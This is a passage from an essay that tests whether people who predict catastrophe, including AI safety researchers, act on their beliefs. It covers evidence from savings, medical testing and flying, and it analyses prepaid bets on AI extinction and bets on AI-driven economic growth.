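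The sample was also small. Even if the 23 had been chosen at random from Camping's congregation, finding one dissenter among them would be statistically consistent with up to 22% of the congregation doubting him.

The stakes were modest too. A volunteer who expected the world to go on, and who circled every amount from $5 up, could expect about $79 if the draw took place. Insisting on $5 today cost her about $37 on average in the 50% condition and less than $5 in the 6% condition. A doubter might pay that much to keep feeling loyal. The followers chose much the same in both conditions, although refusing to wait cost about eight times as much in the 50% condition, which counts against that explanation. But with about a dozen people in each condition, the economists could have detected only a large difference, and ethics rules kept them from offering sums big enough to settle the matter.

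The two conditions also tested a theory of incentive-driven belief. In the economists' model, people choose what to believe, so the followers need not have been convinced by evidence. Full belief in the Rapture has a reward, because the doctrine says that only true believers are saved, but it also has a cost, because believers will have put aside too little money if the world survives. People who already find the prophecy fairly plausible choose to believe it completely, and a higher cost should turn the waverers among them back into sceptics. The experiment found no such waverers. It is strong evidence that the followers were not merely performing their belief, but it cannot show whether they believed because of the evidence or because of the promised reward.

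After 21 May the economists could no longer reach the volunteers, so they read an online forum where many followers were still posting. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the forum's moderator moved it to midnight in Jerusalem in a 6,600-word essay. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that he had forgotten daylight saving time. New dates followed until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. The forum's members were not necessarily the people who had turned down $500, but they belonged to the same movement, and their belief was probably not all for show. Sincere believers therefore seem to have kept postponing the date, a habit that critics sometimes treat as a sign of bad faith in forecasters.

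### Beliefs without a deadline

The Adventists resemble AI safety researchers more than Camping's followers do. On average they gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come within their lifetimes, but they were willing to wait four weeks for a few extra dollars. This is consistent with sincere belief. If the 40% is spread evenly over 35 years, the chance that Judgment Day falls in any particular four weeks is about 0.1%, which should raise the smallest payment they would wait for by less than a cent.

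The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs, assuming that everyone is as patient as the median Adventist and indifferent to risk, and that money is useless if the event happens. Two rows use the yearly risks implied by Hubinger's and Shlegeris's statements.

| Belief | Chance within four weeks | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No risk at all | 0% | $7.00 |
| Judgment Day, 40% in 35 years | 0.1% | $7.01 |
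| Hubinger, at least 1% a year | 0.1% | $7.01 |
| Shlegeris, about 20% in a year | 1.7% | $7.12 |
| Even chance by a date within the four weeks | 50% | $14 |
| 90% chance by that date | 90% | $70 |
| Camping's followers | at least 98.6% | $500 or more |

Most of the change in the cutoff comes in the last few rows. The cutoff is proportional to 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the probability of doom before the payment, and this expression stays close to 1 until *b* is large. The method can therefore easily identify a person who is certain of doom, but it would be hard to use it to distinguish Shlegeris from someone who has never thought about AI. Adventists' cutoffs varied by far more than twelve cents for reasons unrelated to doomsday.

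A longer wait would increase the effect of both the belief and ordinary impatience. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 20% a year and would otherwise want 10% more money for each year of waiting. She would need about $25 in five years to give up $5 today. So would someone with no fear of AI who wants 38% more for each year. Such impatience is not rare with small sums, since the median Adventist wanted 40% more for waiting four weeks. An experimenter would have to measure each person's patience separately or compare large groups, and also persuade people that a cheque dated five years ahead would be honoured.

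### How much fear changes saving

The Cold War provides more evidence than Camping's prediction does about people who think a catastrophe could come at any time over many years. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought the chance of a world war within ten years was at least even. By 1989 the figure was 29%. Most Americans assumed that such a war would be nuclear.

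*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compares private saving rates in twenty rich countries in 1981–84 with the share of people in each who told Gallup that the chance of world war was at least 50%. After adjusting for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and the number of older men still working, Slemrod found that the saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where that share was ten points higher. The United States had the highest share in the sample, at 54.5%, and nearly the lowest saving rate, at 9.6%. The version published in 1990 covers nineteen countries and gives the same 4.1-point difference.

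That estimate is too large to be the effect of fear alone. The average saving rate in the sample was about 15%, so if another tenth of the population stopped saving altogether, the rate would fall by about 1.5 points. Everyone else in those countries may have been more afraid too, but it seems more likely that the fearful countries differed from the calm ones in some other way. Slemrod also gave larger countries more weight. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is compatible with no effect.

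Two other studies link fear or expectation of nuclear war to lower saving without comparing countries. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, studied the United States from 1948 to 1993 and found that expectations of war reduced saving in much of the period. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who reported more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down, even after accounting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Respondents had nothing to gain by exaggerating their fear to an interviewer.

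People who expect to die early for ordinary reasons also save less. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, found that young Americans underestimate their chances of survival and old ones overestimate theirs. An early version gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8%. His estimate amounts to a 1.5% chance of dying each year, a little more than the minimum yearly risk of extinction implied by Hubinger's statement. Most young Americans have jobs, pay rent and have some savings, and their finances are therefore a rough guide to how people behave when they sincerely believe in a risk of that size.

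In a standard model of lifetime saving, these beliefs made the young save 26% less than they would have with correct survival odds. An earlier draft gave about 10%, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's design. The survey behind the model allows a more direct comparison. Heimer and colleagues asked nearly 5,000 Americans how likely they were to survive for one, two, five or ten years and subtracted the official odds for their age and sex. The table compares people two standard deviations below the average on this measure with people two standard deviations above it, roughly the most pessimistic 2.5% of the sample and the most optimistic 2.5%.

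| | Very pessimistic | Very optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more than they earn | 13% | 5% |
| Spend all they earn | 40% | 24% |
| Save about a tenth of their income | 33% | 50% |
| Save about a quarter | 11% | 17% |
| Expect to use their savings any time now | 30% | 13% |
| Expect to leave them for at least ten years | 22% | 44% |

The link between optimism and saving was at least as strong as the link between financial literacy and saving, and most of it remained after the economists adjusted for income and education. Even so, 47% of the very pessimistic saved a tenth of their income or more, compared with 71% of the very optimistic. Saving that much was therefore only 1.5 times as likely for an optimist as for a pessimist, a figure statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If an observer thought someone was equally likely to be either, and then learned that she saved that much, he should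 put the chance that she is a pessimist at 40%. This is some evidence that she is an optimist, but not nearly enough to accuse her of pretending to be a pessimist.

The comparison may even overstate the effect of belief. The economists could not ethically make people more afraid of dying, so they studied people who were already pessimistic. If hard lives make people both pessimistic and short of money, pessimism explains less of the difference than it appears to.

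### Acting as if the risk were zero

People sometimes ignore even a very large risk to their own lives. Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that ends healthy life at about fifty. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a cheap, accurate DNA test can show whether they did. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2011) reports that fewer than 10% of people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. The study included 1,001 people who had chosen not to be tested, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper.

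People who stayed untested made decisions about children, savings and work as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behaved differently. The untested did not plan for something in between, as someone with an even chance of losing decades of healthy life might be expected to do.

Oster and colleagues propose an explanation called optimal expectations. A person at risk of Huntington's gets pleasure today from expecting a good future, so she has a reason to believe that her future is better than the evidence suggests. But optimism will lead her to plan badly if she turns out to be ill. She settles on the belief that best balances the two and acts on it consistently. She avoids the test because a positive result would take away her freedom to choose an optimistic belief. Faith in the Rapture works in much the same way in the model of Camping's followers, except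 that they expect the end of the world rather than good health.

Critics could use the Huntington's study against the AI researchers. People at risk who had not been tested gave optimistic estimates of their own risk, and their plans fitted those estimates. By contrast, if a researcher publicly gives extinction a 50% chance and plans for old age, her plans do not match what she says. She may believe that estimate when she thinks about her work and a more optimistic one when she thinks about her mortgage. The study makes this plausible because it shows how strong the motive for optimism is, but its subjects did not have to hold two different estimates at once.

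People do change their plans after a diagnosis of a life-shortening disease. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who had started out with the same risk of Huntington's disease, some of whom turned out to have the mutation. The carriers completed less education and job training. A 10% shorter life expectancy went with about 10% lower college attendance (an elasticity of about 1). In the working paper, Oster and colleagues had estimated an elasticity of 0.40 for completing college, so the response may be weaker for people who have already enrolled.

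These numbers give a crude idea of how much a sincere belief about AI should affect education. An eighteen-year-old who would otherwise live to eighty can expect to live to about 64 if she faces an extra 1% risk of death every year. Her life expectancy is 20% shorter, so an elasticity of 1 implies that college attendance would fall by about a fifth among people who shared her belief. Most of those who would otherwise have gone would still go, so you couldn't tell from one student's enrolment whether she believed in the risk.

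### Actions that help only if others join in

Americans who feared nuclear war did even less in politics than with their savings. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies and concluded that ordinary people in effect gave themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. They expected a nuclear war to bring total destruction and did not expect to survive it. But they seldom worried about it, and Fiske wrote, "Most people do nothing." They didn't write to their representatives, sign petitions or give money to campaigns, although most of them supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

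Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend of hers who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying from it. The friend believed she could do nothing to change the odds, so she went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial, but nobody suggested that she didn't believe her doctor.

The citizens' inaction is fairly easy to explain. A one-in-three chance of war over forty years is about 1% a year. A petition achieves something only if many people sign it, and Fiske found no evidence that people expected their own efforts to make a difference. By contrast, someone who spends her savings before a war benefits whatever her neighbours do. Saving should therefore respond to fear more than activism does, which fits what Slemrod and Russett found. A researcher who believes the world is in danger but doesn't join protests may think protests are useless.

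Climate researchers are the closest professional parallel to AI safety researchers, because they also study a danger for a living and warn the public about it. Flying is among the most polluting things they do. *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 1,408 academics. It compares 219 people for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work with about 830 for whom it was no part. The climate researchers typically took about five work flights a year and the others about four. The climate researchers did more fieldwork, but this explained only part of the difference. A second survey, of 362 researchers, also found that those who worked on climate flew more.

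The climate researchers nevertheless said they were more concerned about the effects of travel and felt more responsible for them. Whitmarsh and colleagues detected no relation between how much a person worried about climate change and how many work flights they took. The strongest predictors were being a professor and flying a lot on holiday. European researchers flew less, probably because they could take trains.

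Climate researchers in the survey flew more than researchers in fields such as history and chemistry, but they were more likely to have changed their travel plans because of carbon emissions. In the previous year, 29% of them had skipped a work event for this reason, compared with 5% of the others, and 38% had chosen another means of transport, compared with 17%. They were also more likely to have paid to offset their flights. Their belief did change their behaviour, but their jobs required so much travel that counting their flights would not reveal the change.

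The second survey included an experiment that separated intentions from habits in a similar way. Some of the researchers surveyed read about the environmental damage done by flying, some read about its injustice to the poor, and the rest read instructions for changing a car tyre. Both texts on flying made people more willing to say that they would fly less. A sense of personal obligation and responsibility strongly predicted these intentions. But intending to fly less is much easier than turning down a conference, and Whitmarsh and colleagues did not check whether people flew less afterwards.

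A safety researcher's pension balance reflects her salary and her employer's scheme, just as a professor's flights reflect his job. It would be more informative to know whether she reduced her contributions when her timeline shortened. Evidence of such changes is harder to get, and it often comes from the person whose sincerity is in question. The climate researchers reported their own skipped conferences, and someone who only professed concern could have made the same claim just as easily.

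## Bets on the end of the world

A bet has written terms and a payment date, so it is harder to fake than a claim to have changed one's habits. But an ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because a believer who wins won't be alive to collect. If Alice bets Bob $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030, she can lose money but never win any, so she should refuse even if she is certain she is right.

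In a prepaid bet, Bob pays Alice at the start, and she repays him with a premium if the world survives the deadline. She can spend the money in the meantime. The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called this "uninsurance", because Alice collects first and pays out only if things turn out fine. He thought insurers could arrange it, since Lloyd's already covers happy events such as a hole in one.

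Jones saw that the main difficulty would be convincing Bob that Alice would repay. He suggested that someone who expected US government bonds to be worthless in twelve years might owe $2 for each $1 she received if she put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if she didn't. Those terms amount to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. About half of the higher rate therefore compensates Bob for the risk that Alice cheats or goes broke, and doesn't reflect their disagreement about the future.

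### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The best-known prepaid bet is between Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks fears about AI are fanciful, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a safety researcher and advocate who co-founded the institute that Soares now heads. Caplan published the terms in January 2017 in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not aligned with human values ends the world before 1 January 2030.

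The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan wins even if AI has taken over and spared a few people. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their own control to destroy the world. Both men's heirs inherit the bet, but Yudkowsky's have to pay only if he leaves them more than $200.

The break-even probability of such a bet depends on the discount rate. If the sceptic pays *X* now, the believer owes *Y* after *T* years, and both discount later money at a yearly rate *d*, the break-even probability of extinction is

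*p* = 1 − (*X*/*Y*) × (1 + *d*)^*T*.

The believer expects to gain if she thinks extinction is more likely than the break-even probability, and the sceptic expects to gain if he thinks it is less likely. With no discounting, Yudkowsky's break-even probability is 50%, because an even chance of owing $200 costs him $100 on average. At a discount rate of 3% above inflation, $200 in thirteen years is worth about $136 today, and the break-even probability falls to about 27%. At 5.5%, the $200 is worth $100 today, so Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of extinction is zero.

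Yudkowsky therefore has a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% real interest, which he needn't repay if everyone dies. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. He thought higher rates very unlikely, though much more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Chow and colleagues note that real rates in their data never exceeded 5%, so 5.5% is a good return for a lender. But unsecured private borrowers usually pay more than such market rates, so someone with no fear of AI could sensibly accept Caplan's terms. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's post, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from putting two well-known people on record.

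The economist Robin Hanson had made this objection ten years earlier. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed that someone who expected gold to become worthless in 2020 could receive an ounce a year until then and pay back two ounces a year for the decade after. Hanson replied that such bets would mostly reveal interest rates, which depend on both beliefs about the future and preferences about when to have money. In the comments on the forum post *Betting on bad futures*, Yudkowsky called the objection "a bit knockdown" and wrote that he should have just said "Oops".

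Prepaid bets, like other debts, also appeal to people who expect AGI to make everybody rich, because they would hardly notice repaying $200. Accepting such a bet therefore doesn't show whether someone expects doom or riches. One remedy is to let the stakes grow with the economy. *Bets on an Extreme Future* describes a wager over whether AGI based on copies of human brains will control more computing power than other AGI. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in broad US share funds is worth when the bet is settled. The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense.

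Yudkowsky gave a different reason for betting. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the survival of the world. In the comments under Caplan's post, he stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He added that readers might still draw conclusions from his first instinct that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

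The terms of an older bet would reveal more about Yudkowsky's beliefs, but the $10 he received is too little to make anyone think hard about the odds. A commenter who goes by entirelyuseless reported paying him the money in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. With no discounting, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that outcome a 1% chance. Accepting is therefore consistent with thinking that such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, but also with doubting that anyone will ever build one. The repayment is a hundred times the loan, so ordinary interest explains much less of the terms than it does in the bet with Caplan.

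### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn has bet much larger sums on extinction. He is an investor and an advocate for pausing AI, not a safety researcher. In 2024 he thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom.

His first large bet was with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had mostly donated to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare. Grilo (2024) announced the bet on 4 June in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Grilo can take the money himself or name a charity, and expects to choose The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

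The second bet is with Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, posted on his blog *Bet On It* on 21 April, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan wrote that only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him before, although Colbourn said in 2024 that he had already tried and failed to interest Caplan.

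All three bets double the sceptic's money, but Colbourn has less than four years to repay it and Yudkowsky has thirteen. The table shows how much this difference in repayment time changes the price.

| Bet | Term | Real interest per year | Break-even, no discounting | Break-even at 3% | Break-even at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 years | 5.5% | 50% | 27% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 years | 20.8% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
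| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 years | 20.6% | 50% | 44% | 40% |

Few people with good credit would borrow at 20% above inflation, so Colbourn's bets are harder to explain as ordinary loans. Their break-even probability also depends much less on assumptions about his patience. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% removes most of the break-even probability in Yudkowsky's bet but lowers Colbourn's by only about four points. At 3%, accepting makes financial sense for Yudkowsky if he puts the risk of extinction above about 2.4% a year. For Colbourn, the threshold is nearly 15% a year.

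Caplan called the new bet a much better deal for himself than the old one. He argued that believers should think the opposite, because AI had developed faster since 2017 than most people expected. Both can be right if the believer's estimate of the yearly risk has risen about sixfold.

The sceptics' acceptance shows little about what they believe. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, but he could have accepted the bet with a far higher estimate. He expected his investments to return 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by the time of repayment. Since he would receive €20,000, he needed only a 60% chance of repayment, so the bet made sense for him as long as he put the combined chance of extinction and default below 40%.

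### An offer of up to $250,000

Colbourn had been offering a similar bet on the social network X for about a year before he and Grilo agreed on theirs. Anyone could pay him up to $250,000 and receive double in five years, a return of about 15% a year. He told Grilo that one person had accepted the offer, for about $30.

Lack of trust explains this better than the idea that people secretly agree with him about extinction. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to keep the money she will owe if it doesn't, and a lender who knows this will stay away. One commenter on *Betting on bad futures* thought that believing in doom next year was evidence that someone couldn't be trusted with a loan. Others replied that Alice could go back to work to earn the money, or pledge her house and keep living in it. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem in their Rapture experiment because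 they paid the believers and never had to collect from them.

Colbourn looked for a way to guarantee repayment and found something wrong with each:

- His reputation was worth more to him than the stakes, but he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it.
- He was willing to pledge a rental house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that the contract would not be enforceable.
- An escrow agent could hold the money, but both sides would have to trust the agent and Colbourn would be unable to use the money in the meantime.
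- A contract that runs automatically on a blockchain would need far more collateral than the bet was worth, in case the price of his cryptocurrency fell.

Grilo was more confident that Colbourn would repay him because Colbourn's motive was altruistic. Grilo also felt that the payment to PauseAI was much like the donations he already made. In March 2025, another forum post provided a legal template for a conditional gift as an alternative to bets on AI doom.

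Grilo's announcement brought Colbourn several offers to bet $1,000 to $10,000, and one person was willing to go up to six figures. Many of the offers came from people in the effective altruism movement, who tend to take AI risk seriously and only thought his dates were too early. By then Colbourn had become choosier and wanted to bet against an "effective accelerationist", someone who favours faster AI development and dismisses the danger, because he thought beating such a person would send a stronger message.

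### Money locked up for repayment

Some of the sharpest criticism of Colbourn's bets came from people who share his fears. Yudkowsky argued in an exchange with him that someone who expects the world to end gains nothing financially from such a bet if he has to lock up the money for repayment. Suppose Colbourn takes Grilo's €10,000 for PauseAI and locks up €20,000 of his own to repay him. He could have done at least as well without the bet. The table ignores interest.

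| Choice | Reaches PauseAI now | Colbourn has left if the world survives |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet and lock up €20,000 | €10,000 | nothing |
| Refuse and donate €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Refuse and donate €20,000 | €20,000 | nothing |

One commenter under Grilo's post concluded that no beliefs could make the bet rational for Colbourn. The commenter reasoned that if Colbourn is sure of doom, he should refuse the bet and donate everything, and if he thinks survival is possible, he can donate half and keep half.

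Colbourn replied that he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term, because he gave humanity roughly an even chance of surviving the next five years. That alone doesn't justify the bet, since he could have donated €10,000 from those savings and had more left than the bet would leave him. But he also expected his start-up shares and cryptocurrency to more than double in value if the world survived. If the locked €20,000 grows by a factor *g*, he has 20,000*g* − 20,000 left after paying Grilo. If he donates €10,000 of his own instead, he has 10,000*g*. The bet therefore leaves him better off when *g* is greater than 2, whatever his probability of extinction.

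Another commenter had noticed this, and wrote that a bet on doom can benefit the believer only if she plans to spend all her money before she has to repay, or if she is really betting on high investment returns. Colbourn answered that only "an immoral sociopath" would spend the money and ignore the consequences of not repaying. A third person disagreed. He thought a believer who expected to be dead in four years might reasonably care less about her reputation than about preventing doom, so he was wary of accepting such bets himself. Colbourn replied that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had created the danger from AI.

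In a third case, the believer repays from something she can't spend today, such as future wages or a house she can't easily sell. She can then spend the sceptic's money now without setting aside any of her own. But the sceptic has less security and so will want a higher premium.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought Colbourn had paid too much, because he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency already cost about 10% a year and might get more expensive. He preferred the bet mainly because he wanted people to see it.

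### What a bet shows about the bettor

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan provides almost no evidence of what he believed in 2017. The terms were reasonable for a loan, the sum was trivial, and he said that the idea began as a joke. His reputation was a larger stake than the $200, because critics will remember that he lost if people are still alive in 2030. But an advocate may accept that damage to his reputation in exchange for attention now, whether or not he expects to win.

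Colbourn's bet with Grilo is much better evidence. If he privately thought extinction impossible, he was agreeing to pay €20,000 in 2028 for €10,000 of campaigning in 2024 and some publicity. Someone who only wanted attention could have got it for less money. But Colbourn did want attention, and one commenter objected that public bets are less informative when people accept a financial loss for their cause. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss, since he gave roughly even odds that he would never have to repay.

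The bet is fair evidence that Colbourn takes the danger seriously, but little evidence of whether his probability of doom is 50% or 20%. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, so on the risk of doom alone he should expect to lose slightly. With a discount rate of 3%, he should expect to gain slightly. His hopes for his investments and his wish to fund PauseAI early could each justify the bet at a far lower probability of doom.

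His open offer could have been stronger evidence than either bet if he thought somebody might accept it, because a single taker at the full amount would have left him owing $500,000. But after a year with one taker, he could be fairly sure that nobody would risk a large sum without a guarantee, so he risked little by keeping the offer open. His continued search for a workable guarantee is better evidence that he was sincere, since an insincere person would have been better off without one.

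Refusing such a bet is weak evidence of disbelief, even for people who state high probabilities. Under the terms of Caplan's 2026 bet, someone with a 3% discount rate should accept only if she thinks extinction by 2030 is at least 44% likely. If the yearly risk is constant, Hubinger's minimum of 10% in ten years implies about 4% over the term of the bet, and Soares's minimum of 50% implies about 23%. Christiano and Shlegeris give figures that would be high enough, but they are for AI takeover and the end of normal life, and Caplan would win if either left biological humans on the surface of the Earth. All four could therefore refuse the bet without contradicting anything they have said.

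Caplan finds it telling that so few of Yudkowsky's many followers have come forward to bet, and adds that people who took doom seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. His challenge is strongest against someone who puts the probability of extinction before 2030 well above one half and has no cheaper way to borrow. Even that person might refuse to bet if they want to persuade others, because a public loss in 2030 would make later warnings easier to dismiss.

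A more informative bet would be large, private and short enough that patience matters little, and the believer would secure it with something she can't spend before the deadline. Colbourn's repayment to Grilo is due in January 2028. If he pays, sceptics will have at least one example of a believer who lost such a bet and honoured it.

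## Bets on AI milestones and economic growth

Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, but two people who disagree about AI can largely avoid this problem by betting on something they both expect to be alive to see. They might bet on whether AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or on whether it will make the American economy grow several times faster than usual. Neither side pays anything at the start, so interest rates matter much less than in a prepaid bet.

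The two sides of such a bet need a milestone that captures their disagreement, wording that both will still accept years later, and someone to judge doubtful cases. The loser also has to pay in an economy that AI may have transformed, and by then the winner may be too rich to care about the money or poor enough to need it badly.

### The growth bet of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a bet on the social network X about whether AI would soon cause explosive growth. Within two days he and four other people had agreed the terms, which *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. There are three separate bets at the same odds, totalling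 $60,000 against $240,000. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

Albanie is the closest of the five to being a safety researcher. He works on machine learning and co-wrote Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AGI safety. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, and neither Cohen nor Ho appears to work on AI safety. Only MacAskill has said much about his finances. In 2022 he was living on about £26,000 a year and giving away the rest of his income. If he still lives on that amount, a $10,000 loss would be nearly a third of his yearly budget, though he might cover it by donating less.

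Several clauses are meant to prevent disputes over what counts as growth. The most important compares GDP per person in each quarter with the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a deep recession and returns to 100 a year later. That is 17.6% growth in a year, but the fast-growth side would not win unless output reached 115. A steady boom could also miss the threshold. If US output per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, it would end up two and a half times as high, and Moll and Ho would still win.

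The population figure counts only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the first estimate of growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. They ignore any revisions published after the bet has settled. A neutral arbiter will decide any remaining disputes, but the bettors have not yet chosen one.

All the sums rise with consumer prices, so $40,000 will buy as much when the bet settles as it did in August 2026. There is no escrow, so the bettors rely on one another's honour and reputation. Default is less of a worry than in Colbourn's bets, because nobody has received money that he might spend before having to repay it. But the people betting against Ho still have to trust him to pay the $200,000 he could owe.

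Unusually, MacAskill can't make any money for himself from his bet with Moll. He pays Moll in cash if he loses, but if he wins, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival.

### What odds of four to one imply

Someone who bets on fast growth wins $4 for each $1 staked, so he expects to break even if his probability of a boom, *p*, is 20% (4*p* = 1 − *p*).

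This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner whether or not the boom happens. If a dollar in the boom is worth *m* times as much to him, he breaks even when 4*mp* = 1 − *p*, so

*p* = 1/(1 + 4*m*).

If a dollar is worth half as much to him in the boom, the break-even probability is about 33%. The same adjustment applies to his opponent, Moll, who pays only in a boom. If a dollar would be worth half as much to Moll then, he should accept the bet even if he thinks the chance of a boom is 30%.

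How far *m* falls depends on how much richer the bettor becomes and how risk-averse he is. The table uses log utility for an ordinary bettor and the much higher risk aversion in Chen's model of the stock market (γ = 4) for a cautious one.

| Bettor's spending in the boom | Worth of a dollar | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a quarter (cautious) | 3.2 | 7% |
| Stays the same | 1 | 20% |
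| Rises by 15% (ordinary) | 0.87 | 22% |
| Rises by 15% (cautious) | 0.57 | 30% |
| Doubles (ordinary) | 0.5 | 33% |
| Quadruples (ordinary) | 0.25 | 50% |

A person who expects to lose his wages to AI if a boom comes could sensibly accept the bet as insurance, even if he thinks a boom is unlikely. MacAskill's winnings go to charity, so for him *m* depends on how much good a safety charity could do with another $40,000 after growth has exploded. The money might do very little good by then, or it might do a lot because the danger is at its height.

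Doubts about payment also raise the break-even probability. A bettor on fast growth who has a 75% chance of collecting needs a 25% probability of a boom to break even. The risk of extinction lowers the threshold slightly, because he wouldn't have to pay if humanity went extinct. If he is sure of being paid when he wins but sees a 20% chance of extinction before the bet settles, he breaks even at 16%.

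Bryan Caplan dealt with the changing value of money differently when he bet against the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett in 2023. Barnett wins if the world economy grows by more than 30% in a year before 2043. Caplan explained in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 would be "a trivial sum" if Barnett turned out to be right, so they tied the stakes to the US stock market. If Caplan loses, he pays whatever $2,000 of US shares bought in July 2023 are worth by then, and if Barnett loses, he pays the value of $500 of the same shares. If Barnett has log utility and his wealth rises in line with the stock market, the larger payment exactly offsets the lower value of each dollar, and his break-even probability stays at 20%. A commenter on *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* suggested staking a percentage of each person's net worth, which has a similar effect but would require the bettors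 to value everything they own.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), but didn't think either side was bullshitting.

### Expecting AGI without a boom

The growth bet is a poor test of AGI timelines, because a person can expect AGI soon and still bet on Moll's side. Moll comes close to doing so. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that they are "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. Growth that fast would require rapid automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI had automated, and firms and customers willing to invest and buy. They think 4–5% a year is a more reasonable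 baseline. At 4.7%, the economy would double in fifteen years.

Barnett, on the opposite side of this argument, also separates AGI from growth. In *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022), he said that AI could probably be general and dangerous well before it could push world growth above 30%. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, took a similar view of unemployment. Vasco Grilo, the donor who bet against Colbourn, had also bet that US unemployment would be below 8% in 2027, as he described in his 2025 post *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*. Kwa commented that he thought he would take Grilo's side, because robots would not be good enough by then and people who lost their jobs to AI could find others.

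Betting on a normal economy therefore doesn't show that a researcher secretly has long timelines. Betting on fast growth is stronger evidence of a researcher's views on AGI, since it is hard to see what else could raise output per person by 15% in a year.

### Judges and wording

Caplan has another AI bet, still open, with Holden Karnofsky, which covers both a boom and a disaster. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times as large as in 2024, or at most half as large. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined chance of these two outcomes is about 17%. Quadrupling in twenty years requires average growth of 7.2% a year, well below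 the rate in the 2026 growth bet but sustained for much longer.

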